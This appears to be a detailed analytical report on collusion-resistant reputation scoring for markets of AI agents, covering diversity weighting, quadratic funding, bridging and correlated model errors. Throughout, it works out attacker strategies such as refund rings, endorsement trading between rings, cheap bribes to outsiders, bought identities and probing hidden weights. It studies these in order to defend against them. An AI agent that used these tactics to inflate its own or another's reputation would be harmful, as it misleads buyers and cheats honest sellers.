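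Suppose the customs-data service agrees to help the fraudulent translator. A fake customer pays the service $4, and the service quietly sends the money back, perhaps after keeping a small commission. The ledger still shows a $4 purchase from a seller that the importer trusts. Any commission stays within the ring, so the ring loses only network fees. It can then send the same $4 through another fake customer.

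How much this helps depends on which version of the score the buyer uses. With maximum flow, the importer's own payments still set a limit. If *A* is the set of participants in the ring and *m* now counts only what the ring pays to honest sellers, the same reasoning about pipes gives

$$\Pi_{\text{flow}}(b,p^*) \;\le\; m + \sum_{p\in K(b)\cap A} w(b,p)$$

The ring can therefore forge a score up to the amount the importer has spent with its corrupt members, but has to pay honest sellers for any score above that. The importer has spent $4 with the customs-data service, so the translator gets a score of $4 almost free.

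The summed and amplified versions, which predict purchases far better, have no such limit. Each new fake customer can add another $4 to the score, so the translator needs 20 fakes to match a rival with a score of $80. If the service is honest, the translator loses $80. If the service is corrupt, it refunds the money, and each fake needs only three transfers: a payment to the service, a payment to the translator and a refund. At the average fee of 1.7 cents that Ramji and colleagues assume, all 60 transfers cost about a dollar.

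The ring gains most from a member that the buyer has spent a lot with. If the importer had paid the service only one cent, each fake would have cost more in fees than it added to the score. But a buyer would most like to follow the apparent customers of the sellers that get the most regular business. A ring could bribe such a seller to join, or a seller could do honest work for months and then use its position to promote a worse business it also owns.

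AgentValve still limits losses when an established seller turns dishonest, but the limit is higher because it includes all the trust the seller earned through honest work. Buyers don't know the limit has risen because they don't know who is in the ring. Zhang and colleagues also note that a refund can return a payment without removing the trust the payment created, so recorded payments may overstate what an attacker has spent.

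A system that resists fake identities can still be vulnerable to collusion. Anduin makes fake identities expensive by requiring them to pay someone outside the attacker's control, but a colluding ring can avoid this expense by recruiting the recipient.

### When most raters are dishonest

A system that pools everyone's ratings doesn't depend so heavily on the few sellers that one buyer happens to know, but it does depend on the honesty of raters in general. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, present Cairn, a service where agents look up a tool or another agent before using it and rate it afterwards. Cairn is deliberately slow to trust a short record. If *n* is the number of ratings and *s* their sum, with each rating between 0 and 1, the score is

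$$c\,\frac{1+s}{2+n} + (1-c)\,\frac12, \qquad c=\frac{n}{n+3}$$

An unrated agent scores 0.5, and a single rating of zero lowers this only to 0.458. The formula protects well against one bad rater but poorly against many, since twenty perfect ratings on the same day would lift an unrated agent to about 0.90. Ratings gradually lose weight as they age, losing half of it after three days.

The researchers simulated agents that used one another's services and rated them, and averaged the results over 100 runs. Some agents belonged to a clique whose members did good work only for each other, gave each other perfect ratings and gave everyone else zero. When agents chose partners at random, the scores exposed the clique as long as its members were a minority, but detection quickly failed beyond that point. In another test, agents that gave zero to everybody did almost no damage while they were a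 minority, but as they approached half the population, nearly all the honest agents began to look untrustworthy.

In an open market, an attacker can create a majority, which was impossible in these simulations because the number of agents was fixed. At the median fee on Base, an attacker could outnumber all 3,073 of that blockchain's raters for about $8 in rating fees, plus the cost of funding the wallets. To change one translator's score, the attacker would have to outnumber only that translator's raters.

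## Weighting endorsements by diversity

Because fake endorsements are so easy to produce, diversity weighting considers where endorsements come from as well as their number. Colluding agents can endorse each other as often as they like, but they may find it harder to make those endorsements appear to come from unrelated agents.

Suppose the importer's agent is choosing between two translators. Provider A has five endorsements from customers with no connection to one another, and Provider B has twenty from accounts that usually rate alike. On average, the ratings of two of B's endorsers have a correlation of 0.8, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always rise and fall together. All 25 endorsements are top marks, so the two providers have the same average rating, and B ranks higher if endorsements are simply counted.

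A diversity-weighted score could count the distinct partners who gave endorsements, discount endorsers that behave alike or are connected, or look for agreement between groups that usually disagree. These approaches need different data and miss different kinds of collusion rings.

### Counting distinct partners

The number of different parties that have endorsed a provider is the easiest thing to count, since a public ledger already lists them. Provider A has five. Provider B has two if two customers each endorsed it ten times, but twenty if the endorsements came from twenty wallets, even if one person owns them all.

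In *AGNT2*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose a blockchain for agents that buy services from one another. Its reputation score would weight an agent's number of completed jobs by the number of distinct partners it has had. Ruan and Zhang claim that once the effect of new partners levels off, fake jobs among colluders add "at most log-linear growth" to the score, however many jobs the colluders record.

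Ruan and Zhang give no formula to support this. Their threat analysis refers to an appendix that lists the data behind the score: jobs completed, timed out and disputed, disputes lost, and the last time the agent was active. None of these counts distinct partners. The term "log-linear" is also ambiguous. If the score grows with the logarithm of the number of jobs, going from 100 fake jobs to 10,000 would only double it. But computer scientists also use the term for *n* log *n*, which grows faster than the number of jobs and so would not limit the gain from fake ones. Ruan and Zhang leave the weights and the game-theoretic bounds on collusion to later work, and their prototype does not include the data structure that would hold the scores.

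To further deter collusion, the design requires each identity to lock up a minimum deposit, so twenty fake partners would tie up twenty deposits. An automatic check would also flag agents whose trade is spread too evenly, because in ordinary markets a few partners account for most of an agent's business. Ruan and Zhang assume that the colluding agents all serve one principal, which makes their collusion a Sybil attack. Independent colluders would already have posted deposits to run their own businesses, so the requirement would not make collusion more expensive for them.

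Iftekhar, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ReputationChain*, give a complete formula and test it. Their setting is a permissioned supply chain, where a governing body admits each firm and the ledger records whether each deal succeeded. After every deal they calculate a weight *q*:

$$\omega = \frac{1}{1+\eta(c-1)}, \qquad D = \frac{\text{distinct partners}}{\text{total deals}}, \qquad q = \omega D$$

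Here *c* is the number of deals the two firms have done together, and η sets how quickly repeat deals lose value. At η = 0.8, the value used in the main test, a second deal with the same partner has a repeat weight ω of 0.56 and a tenth has 0.12. If B's endorsements come from two customers, the last endorsement has ω = 0.12 and *D* = 0.1, so *q* is about 0.01. A's five endorsements all have a weight of 1.

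Iftekhar and colleagues prove that repeat weights add up slowly. The combined weight of *N* deals with one partner is at most

$$1 + \frac{1}{\eta}\ln\big(1+\eta(N-1)\big)$$

For 1,000 deals this is about 9.4. It is the kind of limit that *AGNT2* claims without showing.

The next step largely removes that limit. To avoid penalizing honest firms with regular customers, the system reduces the discount by giving each success a final weight of 0.4 + 0.6*q*. Every success therefore keeps at least 40% of its value, so 1,000 successful deals with one partner count for at least 400. Failures always count in full, so colluders can't use the discount to make their own failures count for less.

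A firm's score starts at 0.5. After each deal, it moves 35% of the way towards that deal's result, which for a success is 0.5 plus half the product of the deal's risk rating and the final weight. At the simulation's average risk of 0.8, A's five successes raise its score to 0.85, while B's twenty successes with two customers raise its score to only 0.66. But if the ring uses a new wallet for each endorsement, B reaches 0.90 and overtakes A. Two fake deals with different partners raise a new firm's score from 0.5 to 0.73.

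### What happened in the supply-chain simulation

Iftekhar and colleagues simulated 100 firms, including ten colluders that repeatedly traded with each other. They averaged the results of 30 runs, each covering 2,000 deals over 60 days. Deals between colluders succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 88% for honest deals. In the table, the gain is the rise in the colluders' average score from 0.5, and the last column shows how many colluders finished above 0.65, the threshold for trust.

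| Scoring method | Colluders' gain | Colluders above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of results | 0.369 | 100% |
| Moving score that fades with time | 0.359 | 95% |
| Full system without the repeat discount | 0.182 | 85% |
| Full system | 0.144 | 73% |

The full system cut the colluders' gain by 61%. Most of the reduction seems to come from the ratio of distinct partners to deals, since the repeat discount accounts for only 0.037 of it.

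The softening step probably explains why so many colluders still passed. With an average risk of 0.8, a firm that only succeeds with one partner settles at 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.66, just above the threshold. A stronger repeat discount can't lower this value. When the researchers raised η from 0.8 to 1.4, the gain fell only from 0.144 to 0.143. Removing the 40% minimum might help more, but the sensitivity tests did not vary it.

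The importance of the smaller gain depends on how buyers use the score. If buyers always choose the highest-scoring firm, colluders at 0.64 lose business to honest firms at 0.76. If buyers accept any firm above 0.65, nearly three-quarters of the colluders keep the full benefit of their fake record.

The discount also lowered honest firms' average score, from 0.782 to 0.762 when η was raised from 0 to 0.8. The drop could be larger for a business with loyal customers. A translator whose 50 clients each order once a week for a year has 50 distinct partners in 2,600 deals, so *D* is about 0.02, lower than for B's two-customer ring.

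Another test gave one owner up to ten registered identities. The system replaced the repeat discount with a confidence value φ, so that *q* = φ*D*. The governing body sets φ according to how well it has verified a firm, and the test used 0.35 for the fakes. With ten identities, the fakes' average score was 87% of the honest average, compared with 108% under a plain average, but 98% of the fakes still passed the threshold. An open market has no governing body to set φ, and Iftekhar and colleagues say the method reduces inflated scores but does not detect who is cheating.

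The colluders in these simulations followed a fixed pattern and never adjusted to the scoring rule. The researchers list whitewashing, false bad reviews and strategic timing among the attacks they did not test.

### Discounting endorsers that behave alike

If a reputation system simply counts partners, twenty wallets register as twenty opinions. A correlation discount instead gives endorsements less weight the more similarly the endorsers behave, or the more closely they are connected.

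The usual statistical tool is the effective number. Averaging several ratings cancels out some of their errors, but less so when the errors are similar. If each of *n* ratings has variance $s^2$ and the average correlation between two of them is ρ, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{s^2}{n}\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big)$$

The effective number is how many independent ratings would give an equally precise average:

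$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

A's five endorsements are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), so their effective number is 5. B's 20 endorsements have an average correlation of 0.8, so their effective number is 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.8), or about 1.2. More endorsements with the same correlation would hardly help B, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.25 here. B would overtake A only if its average correlation fell below about 0.16.

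The effective number measures the amount of evidence, so it matters only in a score that adjusts for limited evidence. One such score is the core of Cairn's formula, (1 + *s*) / (2 + *n*), where *s* is the sum of the ratings. It gives A a score of 0.86 and B, without a discount, a score of 0.95. If B's twenty ratings count as 1.2, its score drops to 0.69.

A rival could exploit the simple formula to lower a competitor's score. Suppose B's ring also praises A. A now has 25 endorsements with an average correlation of about 0.51, and its effective number of endorsements falls from 5 to 1.9, even though it has lost none of its real support. Applying the formula within each correlated group and adding the results fixes this, giving A 5 + 1.2 = 6.2, but the scorer must know which endorsers belong together.

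Correlation is also hard to measure. Two raters need to have rated several of the same sellers, and many wallets have no such history. If a wallet gives every seller 100, its correlation with other raters is undefined because its ratings never vary. This is true of the 80 wallets on Base that each gave ten agents a perfect score. A scorer has to assume some value for such wallets, and if it assumes zero, the ring's ratings are not discounted.

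Honest raters may also agree because they are judging the same work. Only shared errors make a group's ratings less informative, but identifying those errors would require already knowing how good the translator was.

### Capping each funding source

Connections can stand in for correlation when raters have little history. Xiong and colleagues recommend that ERC-8004 group reviewers by who first funded their wallets, or by a verified identity, and cap the influence of each group. If $n_g$ is the number of endorsements from group *g* and *K* is the cap, the weighted count is

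$$\sum_g \min(K, n_g)$$

With a cap of one, twenty wallets that share a funder count once, and A leads by 5 to 1. The researchers also propose extending the ban on rating one's own agent to every wallet in the owner's funding group. They would limit the weight of each reviewer, because one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times, and give more weight to agents with many distinct reviewers who can prove a transaction.

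Xiong and colleagues did not build or test these rules. A funding cap is better suited to Sybil attacks than to collusion. If B's twenty endorsers were separate firms that had agreed to praise it, each would probably have funded its own wallet, and all twenty endorsements would count. The cap might also count five honest customers of one exchange as a single endorser.

### Plural funding

The best-documented use of a connection discount comes from charitable funding. Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software and other public goods, has used a method called quadratic funding since 2018. A sponsor adds money to small donations so that a project with donations $c_i$ receives a total of

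$$\Big(\sum_i \sqrt{c_i}\Big)^2$$

The sponsor's share is the sum of $\sqrt{c_i c_j}$ over every ordered pair of different donors. A single donation of $20 attracts no subsidy, but twenty donations of $1 attract $380, before Gitcoin scales all subsidies to fit its budget. An owner can therefore gain a large subsidy by splitting $20 among twenty fake donors.

*Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) shows that quadratic funding can misallocate money even when every donor is real. It gives each project the ideal amount if donors care only about their own benefit, but too much if some also care about other people's benefit. A large community whose members care about each other can therefore draw money away from a smaller group that would benefit more, without anyone breaking a rule.

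One remedy is a pairwise discount, which multiplies each pair's contribution by a factor $k_{ij}$ that is lower for donors who usually act together:

$$\sum_{i \ne j} k_{ij}\sqrt{c_i c_j}$$

Suppose each endorsement is a $1 donation, and each pair of donors adds a $2 subsidy multiplied by one minus their correlation. Agent A has five uncorrelated donors and gets a $20 subsidy. Agent B has 20 donors, and the correlation between each pair is 0.8. The discount cuts B's subsidy from $380 to $76, but B still gets more than A because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of donors. *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding* (Miller, Weyl and Erichsen, 2023) reports that pairwise discounting does not meet the paper's technical definition of collusion resistance.

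Connection-Oriented Quadratic Funding, which Miller, Weyl and Kanich designed with Gitcoin's community, compares groups of donors instead of individuals. For each pair of groups *g* and *h*, it takes the donations from people in *g* but not *h* and from people in *h* but not *g*. The project gains only if both sides gave something:

$$\sum_g\sum_h \sqrt{\Big(\sum_{i\in g\setminus h} w_{ig}\,c_i\Big)\Big(\sum_{j\in h\setminus g} w_{jh}\,c_j\Big)}$$

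The weight $w_{ig}$ measures how strongly donor *i* belongs to group *g*, and each donor's weights add up to 1. Gitcoin had little information about its donors' social lives, so it treated the supporters of each project as a group. A donor who splits their donations equally between two projects has a weight of 1/2 in each group.

Suppose A's five donors each gave another $1 to a different project, while B's twenty gave only to B. The three rules produce these subsidies, before scaling:

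| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic funding | $20 | $380 |
| With the pairwise discount | $20 | $76 |
| Connection-Oriented Quadratic Funding | $10 | $0 |

Project B gets no subsidy because all its donors belong to the same group. It would still get none if all twenty donors had also given to the same second project. But a donor who supports only one project never adds any subsidy, even if that donor is honest and independent. A reputation score built this way would ignore customers who had endorsed only one seller.

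Gitcoin had trouble deciding how to group donors. It first looked at public records of event attendance and club membership, but only about 20% of donors had any. It then tried putting donors in the same group only if they had supported exactly the same set of projects. Colluders could have escaped that rule by each making a small donation to a different combination of projects, so Gitcoin dropped it.

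An earlier, stricter formula failed because it gave all projects similar amounts. It guaranteed that if a whole group raised its donations, the subsidy would grow only with the square root of the increase. To do this, it reduced the weight of any donor who shared a group with someone on the other side. Gitcoin's groups overlapped so much that the reduction applied to every donation, and people at Gitcoin worried that good projects no longer stood out. A reputation score could have the same problem in a small market where most traders have some partner in common.

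### How plural funding performed

From late 2023, Gitcoin ran 38 funding rounds that distributed about $4.5 million. The managers of 32 rounds chose the connection-oriented method or a blend of it with ordinary quadratic funding, and those rounds distributed about $4 million. The paper's abstract reports 89% adoption, but 32 out of 38 is 84%, including the blends.

Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteer round managers. All of them thought the new method distributed money better, and one said it had helped discourage projects from gaming the system. Half worried that it gave people less reason to take part, since campaigning for donations now brought in less money. One manager complained that donors who independently reached the same conclusions lost influence, which is the main risk of any correlation discount. One author had worked part-time for Gitcoin during the design.

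The researchers also simulated 25 donors in five groups funding one public good, with 50 trials for each setting. They measured welfare as everyone's benefit from the good minus its cost. The new method came closer to maximum welfare than ordinary quadratic funding or direct donations at every tested level of donors' concern for others, including when that concern was unrelated to the groups. It did better because it avoided overfunding the good.

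This is evidence about allocating subsidies, not about trust in agents. The simulated donors had honest preferences about a good that existed, and none of them vouched for a bad seller. Undervaluing an honest participant also does less harm in a subsidy scheme, because the rest of the money goes to other projects, whereas a reputation score that undervalues an honest translator may lead the buyer to hire a fraud.

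### Rewarding agreement between opposing groups

Belonging to the same groups is only a rough guide to whether people think alike. Another approach, called bridging, infers this from their ratings and rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. The largest bridging system is Community Notes, which the social network X uses to decide which user-written corrections to show under posts.

Users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The system then fits a model that predicts the rating user *u* will give note *n*:

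$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here μ is the general level of ratings, and $i_u$ is how generously the user tends to rate. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive when both are on the same side. The note's helpfulness regardless of viewpoint is $i_n$. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note counts as helpful if $i_n$ is at least 0.40 and as unhelpful if it is −0.08 or lower. Anything in between needs more ratings. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) adds that $f_n$ must be between −0.5 and 0.5, so that a strongly one-sided note can't pass.

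The model could explain one-sided praise either as helpfulness or as a shared viewpoint. It favours the second explanation because fitting it involves a penalty of 0.15 times the square of $i_n$ but only 0.03 times the square of $f_n$. Suppose the endorsements of A and B are ratings of 1, and each is 0.6 higher than the model would otherwise expect. If B's twenty endorsers all sit at position 1 on the viewpoint scale, the best fit minimises

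$$20\,(0.6 - i_n - f_n)^2 + 0.15\,i_n^2 + 0.03\,f_n^2$$

The solution is $i_n$ = 0.10 and $f_n$ = 0.50, so five-sixths of the praise counts as shared viewpoint and B falls well short of 0.40. If A's five endorsers are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the viewpoint effects cancel out, and A passes with $i_n$ = 0.58. (The real system estimates the raters' positions at the same time, while this example treats them as known.)

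X has since added considerably to the basic model. In November 2025, it announced a trial of a new way to combine note scores, according to a comment by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) describes a system with several scoring models, including separate ones for topics and groups of users, along with minimum levels of support and a filter on raters' track records. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* explains that this filter removes people whose ratings often differ from the final decisions. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) lists further safeguards, such as a check for cliques of users who rate together, predictions of which notes will lose their status, and a waiting period to collect more ratings.

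All of X's scoring models still place viewpoints on a single line. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one line is enough by refitting the basic model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.3 million notes, using data from June 2026. They found two largely independent divides, one between left and right and another that they interpret as trust in institutions. Adding the second divide improved predictions of ratings left out of the fitting, while adding a third helped little.

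This matters for notes that people disagree about for reasons other than politics. Among notes with at least 100 ratings and little political division, X published 71.5% of those near the middle of the second divide but only 11.7% of those furthest from it. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful, since their estimated helpfulness was low in both versions of the model. But if two raters share political views and differ in their trust of institutions, a one-line model can't count their agreement as agreement across a divide.

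In an agent market, a divide that matters would be hard to find. Customers of a translation service have no obvious equivalent of left and right. Their agents might differ most in which language model they run on, and a colluding ring could then fake agreement across that divide by renting several models. If honest buyers mostly agree about which translators are good, there may be no stable camps, and the weighting model would have little basis for distinguishing the ring's praise from anyone else's.

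Bridging also needs many ratings from each side. X published 7.8% of Greek-language notes, compared with 10.9% of notes overall. When Andreou and Sirivianos held the number of ratings per note constant, the Greek figure rose to 11.7%, so the shortfall came from too few ratings, not the bridging rule. Few agents on ERC-8004 have enough ratings to show that two opposing groups agree.

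## Whether correlation reveals collusion

A correlation discount protects buyers from collusion only if colluders' endorsements are more correlated than honest ones, whoever calculates the score can observe the correlation, and hiding it costs colluders more than they gain. If any of these conditions fails, the discount won't reliably separate colluding rings from honest groups. It may still be a sensible way to weigh evidence, since twenty raters who make the same mistakes tell a buyer little more than one does.

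### Do colluders rate more alike than honest customers?

There are good reasons to expect colluders' ratings to be correlated. A ring has a limited number of members, so the same accounts keep praising the same sellers, and automating the praise saves effort. *On Finding Dense Subgraphs in Bipartite Graphs* (2018) describes fraudulent accounts as unusually synchronised, a pattern that many fraud detectors look for. Xiong and colleagues saw a similar pattern on ERC-8004, where groups of linked raters moved from agent to agent, reusing the same scores and topic labels.

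Honest groups can look much like colluding ones. Suppose a translator specialises in seafood export papers and has twelve customers, all at one Vietnamese port. They all use and like the same freight company and customs-data service. A rule that counted closely connected endorsers as one would reduce the translator's endorsements from twelve to one. Under the simple score (1 + *s*) / (2 + *n*), the translator would fall from 0.93 to 0.67, although nobody had cheated.

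At some academic conferences, reviewers bid for the papers they want to review, and colluders bid for one another's. *CABAL* (2026) simulates this with 140 reviewers. A standard method for finding closely connected groups flagged 89 reviewers in one setting, including 16 of the 18 colluders, and 77 in another, including 42 of the 47. When everyone bid honestly instead, the method still flagged 17 of the same 18 reviewers and 43 of the same 47, so it was mostly detecting shared research interests. Another method, applied to only the very strongest bids, was right about most of the reviewers it flagged, but it found only about three of the 18 colluders and six of the 47.

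Newcomers can also look correlated by chance. If two raters with unrelated opinions have only five sellers in common, and their ratings follow a bell curve, their measured correlation will exceed 0.5 about one time in five.

*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) estimates how often such tests hurt honest people. Its proposed system, MagMell, ranks researchers partly by how their work is received, and lowers the rank of those with suspicious patterns, such as getting praise mostly from their own field or usually returning it. In simulations, 5.1% of honest researchers lost at least ten percentile points. When 30% of the population had one unusual but legitimate trait, such as an audience mostly within their own field, the rate was 9.5% for that group and 3.5% for everyone else.

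These figures come from invented data, but one cause of the false alarms would also exist in a real market. Most of Prost's tests flag accounts near the bottom of the range for their field, so the tests flag roughly the same share of accounts whether there are many cheats or none.

### Honest agents that make the same mistakes

Agents that run on the same model will often give similar ratings, but so will many that run on different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares 2,485 pairs of models on standard tests. When both models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Coming from the same company raised this rate by only about two percentage points. On questions about Colombian law, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026).

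Other researchers have measured the correlation between models' errors directly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one sentence followed from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) covers product labelling for online shops, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) covers forecasting. The last column of the table below gives the effective number of independent judges.

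| Study | Judges | Mean error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and settings | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2 |

People are more independent than AI models. Correlations between human forecasters' errors are typically 0.1 to 0.3, and Kohli estimates that ten human judges would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on his tests. Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, and Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies.

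Correlation among honest customers could erase most of the difference between the two providers in the earlier example. Provider A had five unrelated customers, and Provider B had twenty ring members with a correlation of 0.8. If A's customers all use leading models with the 0.56 correlation that Hossain and colleagues found, A's effective number of endorsements drops from 5 to 1.5, barely above B's 1.2. If the ring then lowers its own correlation to 0.56, B's effective number rises to 1.7 and B overtakes A.

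Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small, freely available ones. A ring that used both kinds to write its ratings could therefore look more independent than honest customers who all rent the best model they can get.

The correlation between real customers' ratings may be lower than these figures. In the experiments, every model judged the same items, while a translator's customers each judge a different job and give their agents different instructions. But where honest agents do share a blind spot, it is right to discount their ratings. The discount then accurately measures the quality of the evidence, but it is a poor indicator of collusion.

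### What a scorer can observe

Public ledgers give a scorer a lot of data, including old records that it can search again with each new test. Hossain and colleagues also recommend using a small set of questions with known answers to find out which judges make the same mistakes. A market could similarly ask raters to judge a few translations of known quality.

Test questions would identify honest raters with the same weaknesses, but colluders could answer them truthfully and lie only about one another. Average correlation can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues found that when mistakes were concentrated in a small group of judges, measured correlation could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable. A small ring of colluders among many honest raters would create this kind of pattern.

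Even with good measurements, correlation-based weights have had mixed results. The version Kohli tested closed about a fifth of the gap between his panel and independent judges on one dataset, but did worse than a majority vote on another. Hossain and colleagues built a program to choose between majority voting and methods that account for shared errors. It chose majority voting on all eight outside datasets they tried.

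Shared connections can be just as misleading. *On Finding Dense Subgraphs in Bipartite Graphs* points out that legitimate users may share internet addresses or devices with a fraudulent group. Many agents probably run on the same few cloud services, so a shared address would be weak evidence of collusion.

The number of colluders is also unknown. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024) explains that a detector therefore has to recognise the ring as more suspicious than honest groups of every other size.

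### A ring of 51

Suppose 51 firms with different owners agree to each endorse all the others once. Each firm then has one endorsement from each of 50 partners, so a rule that counts distinct partners applies no discount. The owners funded their wallets separately, so a cap on each funding source doesn't help either. At Base's median fee of $0.0027, all 2,550 endorsements cost about $7, or 14 cents per firm.

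A cluster rule would easily catch this ring. Suppose the rule groups raters who give most of their endorsements to one another and counts each group once. Every member of the ring endorses every other member, so any two members have 49 endorsed agents in common. The rule would reduce each member's 50 endorsements to one and its simple score from 0.98 to 0.67.

The ring could respond by making real purchases elsewhere. If each member buys 50 one-cent jobs from unrelated sellers and rates them honestly, only half its ratings go to the ring. Each purchase costs 1.27 cents, including the rating fee. To bring the ring's share down to a tenth, each member would need 450 such purchases.

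A different solution is to trade endorsements with other rings. Suppose 51 rings of 51 members take part, 2,601 agents in all. Each agent endorses one member of each of the other 50 rings and receives one endorsement from each, but none from its own ring. If the organisers otherwise match agents at random, two agents from different rings will have about one endorsed agent in common on average, while two from the same ring will have none.

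| Arrangement | Total cost | Cost per member | Ratings that stay in the member's own ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ring, no disguise | $7 | $0.14 | 100% |
| One ring, 50 outside purchases each | $39 | $0.77 | 50% |
| One ring, 450 outside purchases each | $298 | $5.85 | 10% |
| 51 rings that trade endorsements | $351 | $0.14 | 0% |

Outside purchases can hide the ring from a rule based on each member's ratings, but may not hide it from one based on links between members, because the purchases don't remove those links. *FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) presents a detector for fraudsters who disguise themselves this way and gives upper limits on how much they could achieve.

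Heavy disguise can make colluders easier to detect. In another study of simulated peer review, *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026), colluders added innocent-looking cover bids to hide the collusive ones. Detection was scored from 0 to 1, with credit for finding colluders and penalties for false accusations. One method's score rose from 0.21 to 0.42 as the number of cover bids per collusive bid rose from one to eight. The most heavily disguised colluders made 13.4 bids on average, while honest reviewers made 4.8. Our ring would have a similar problem with 450 purchases per member, because each member would write 500 ratings, while the average rater on Base wrote 40.

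A scorer could also give no credit for outside purchases. Zhang and colleagues designed AgentValve, the payment system that limits buyers' losses, so that a satisfied buyer extends more trust to the seller but the seller extends none in return. A ring member could therefore buy 450 jobs without becoming any more trusted as a seller. The rule also makes it harder for honest newcomers to get started. A new seller can pay a fee to get its first trust from one of a set of agents that the system treats as honest from the beginning.

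Trading between rings is harder to detect. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) cites a campaign on the Chinese social network Weibo in which 3 million fake accounts followed 20 customers. Each customer got followers from a different subset of the accounts, and the density of links in the group was very close to that of legitimate users.

The 2,601 traders would be somewhat less well hidden, because about 1.9% of the possible endorsements among them would exist, roughly 60 times the average density on Base. A scorer examining this group would detect the difference, but it would first have to find the group among all possible groups of agents.

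Trading endorsements with other rings costs no more in fees, but it is harder to organise. In a direct exchange, a member that doesn't receive an endorsement can withhold its own. In a trade between rings, an agent endorses one stranger and waits for an endorsement from another, so the rings need a trusted broker or deposits. Thousands of participants must also keep the arrangement secret.

Whether hiding collusion pays depends on how much the members earn. Xiong and colleagues found that agents on Base with traceable payments had a mean income of $16.74 and a median of 70 cents. Spending $5.85 on outside purchases would make no sense for an agent with the median income, but it could make sense for one earning the mean or more. Trading with other rings costs 14 cents, so it would pay even for many small sellers if it was cheap to organise.

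### The price of an independent endorsement

A ring can avoid most of this work by getting endorsements from outsiders who really are independent. It might pay them or steal their accounts. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* lists account theft among four known forms of disguise.

Diversity weighting makes such endorsements much more valuable. A twenty-first endorser from B's ring would raise B's effective number by only 0.0007, while an unrelated endorser would raise it by 1, nearly 1,400 times as much. Four outsiders would raise B's simple score from 0.69 to 0.86, just enough to overtake A.

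To find the lowest bribe an outsider would accept, let *f* be the fee for posting the endorsement, *q* the chance that someone exposes the deal, and *L* what the outsider would lose if that happened. An outsider that cares only about money will accept a bribe *b* if

$$b \;\ge\; f + qL$$

If exposure also means losing the bribe, the minimum becomes (*f* + *qL*) / (1 − *q*), which is almost the same when *q* is small.

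Suppose the outsider is an established business that would lose $20 in future profit if exposed, and the chance of exposure is 1%. It would need a bribe of at least 20.3 cents, so B could hire four such businesses for about 81 cents. If overtaking A is worth $2 to B, that total is well below what B would gain. The bribes stop being worthwhile only when the chance of exposure reaches about 2.5%.

The correlation discount does not raise the chance of exposure, since a bribed outsider's ratings look unrelated to the ring's. Exposure has to come from another source, such as a disappointed customer or a leaked message.

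B can also look for outsiders with less to lose. A buyer that sells nothing might lose only 10 cents' worth of future benefits. At the same 1% risk it would accept about 0.4 cents, and four would cost B 1.5 cents. A score that rewards independence alone gives these buyers the same weight as the established businesses. The designer could give more weight to endorsers with more to lose, but that would shift influence from small honest customers to large, established agents.

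Another option is to buy a whole identity. Prost predicts that an account bought from a respected researcher would improve four of MagMell's ten indicators and lower only one, which is meant to detect sudden changes in an account's record. He has not tested this. In an agent market, a careful buyer could probably avoid a sudden change by continuing the previous owner's business for a while.

A dishonest seller may not need to bribe anyone if it can earn real praise for easier work. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, studied systems that choose an agent for each task partly from its record on related tasks. They created an attacker with a perfect record at one easy skill and no record at the skill the customer needed. The system chose the attacker, and the average shortfall from the best available agent rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker's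 record was real, so checking its authenticity would not have helped. Ignoring related-task records for agents with no direct experience of the task limited the attack, though attackers could still get around this rule with more effort.

In a translation market, a seller could correct spelling for a hundred unrelated customers, collect an honest endorsement from each, and then use those endorsements to sell bad translations. Separate scores for each kind of work would prevent this, but would leave specialists and newcomers with even fewer endorsements.

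### Hidden or changing weights

A scorer could keep its weights secret, so that colluders wouldn't know how much each endorsement was worth. This would make bribery riskier, because B might pay four outsiders and find that it needed seven. But B can see its own score, and at $0.0027 per test, it can afford to have many different wallets endorse it and learn about the weights from how its score changes.

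Secrecy also prevents honest participants from checking the scores. MagMell's official scoring algorithm would be public, so anyone with a copy of the records could recalculate them. If the algorithm were secret, sellers would have to trust the scorer not to favour its own friends.

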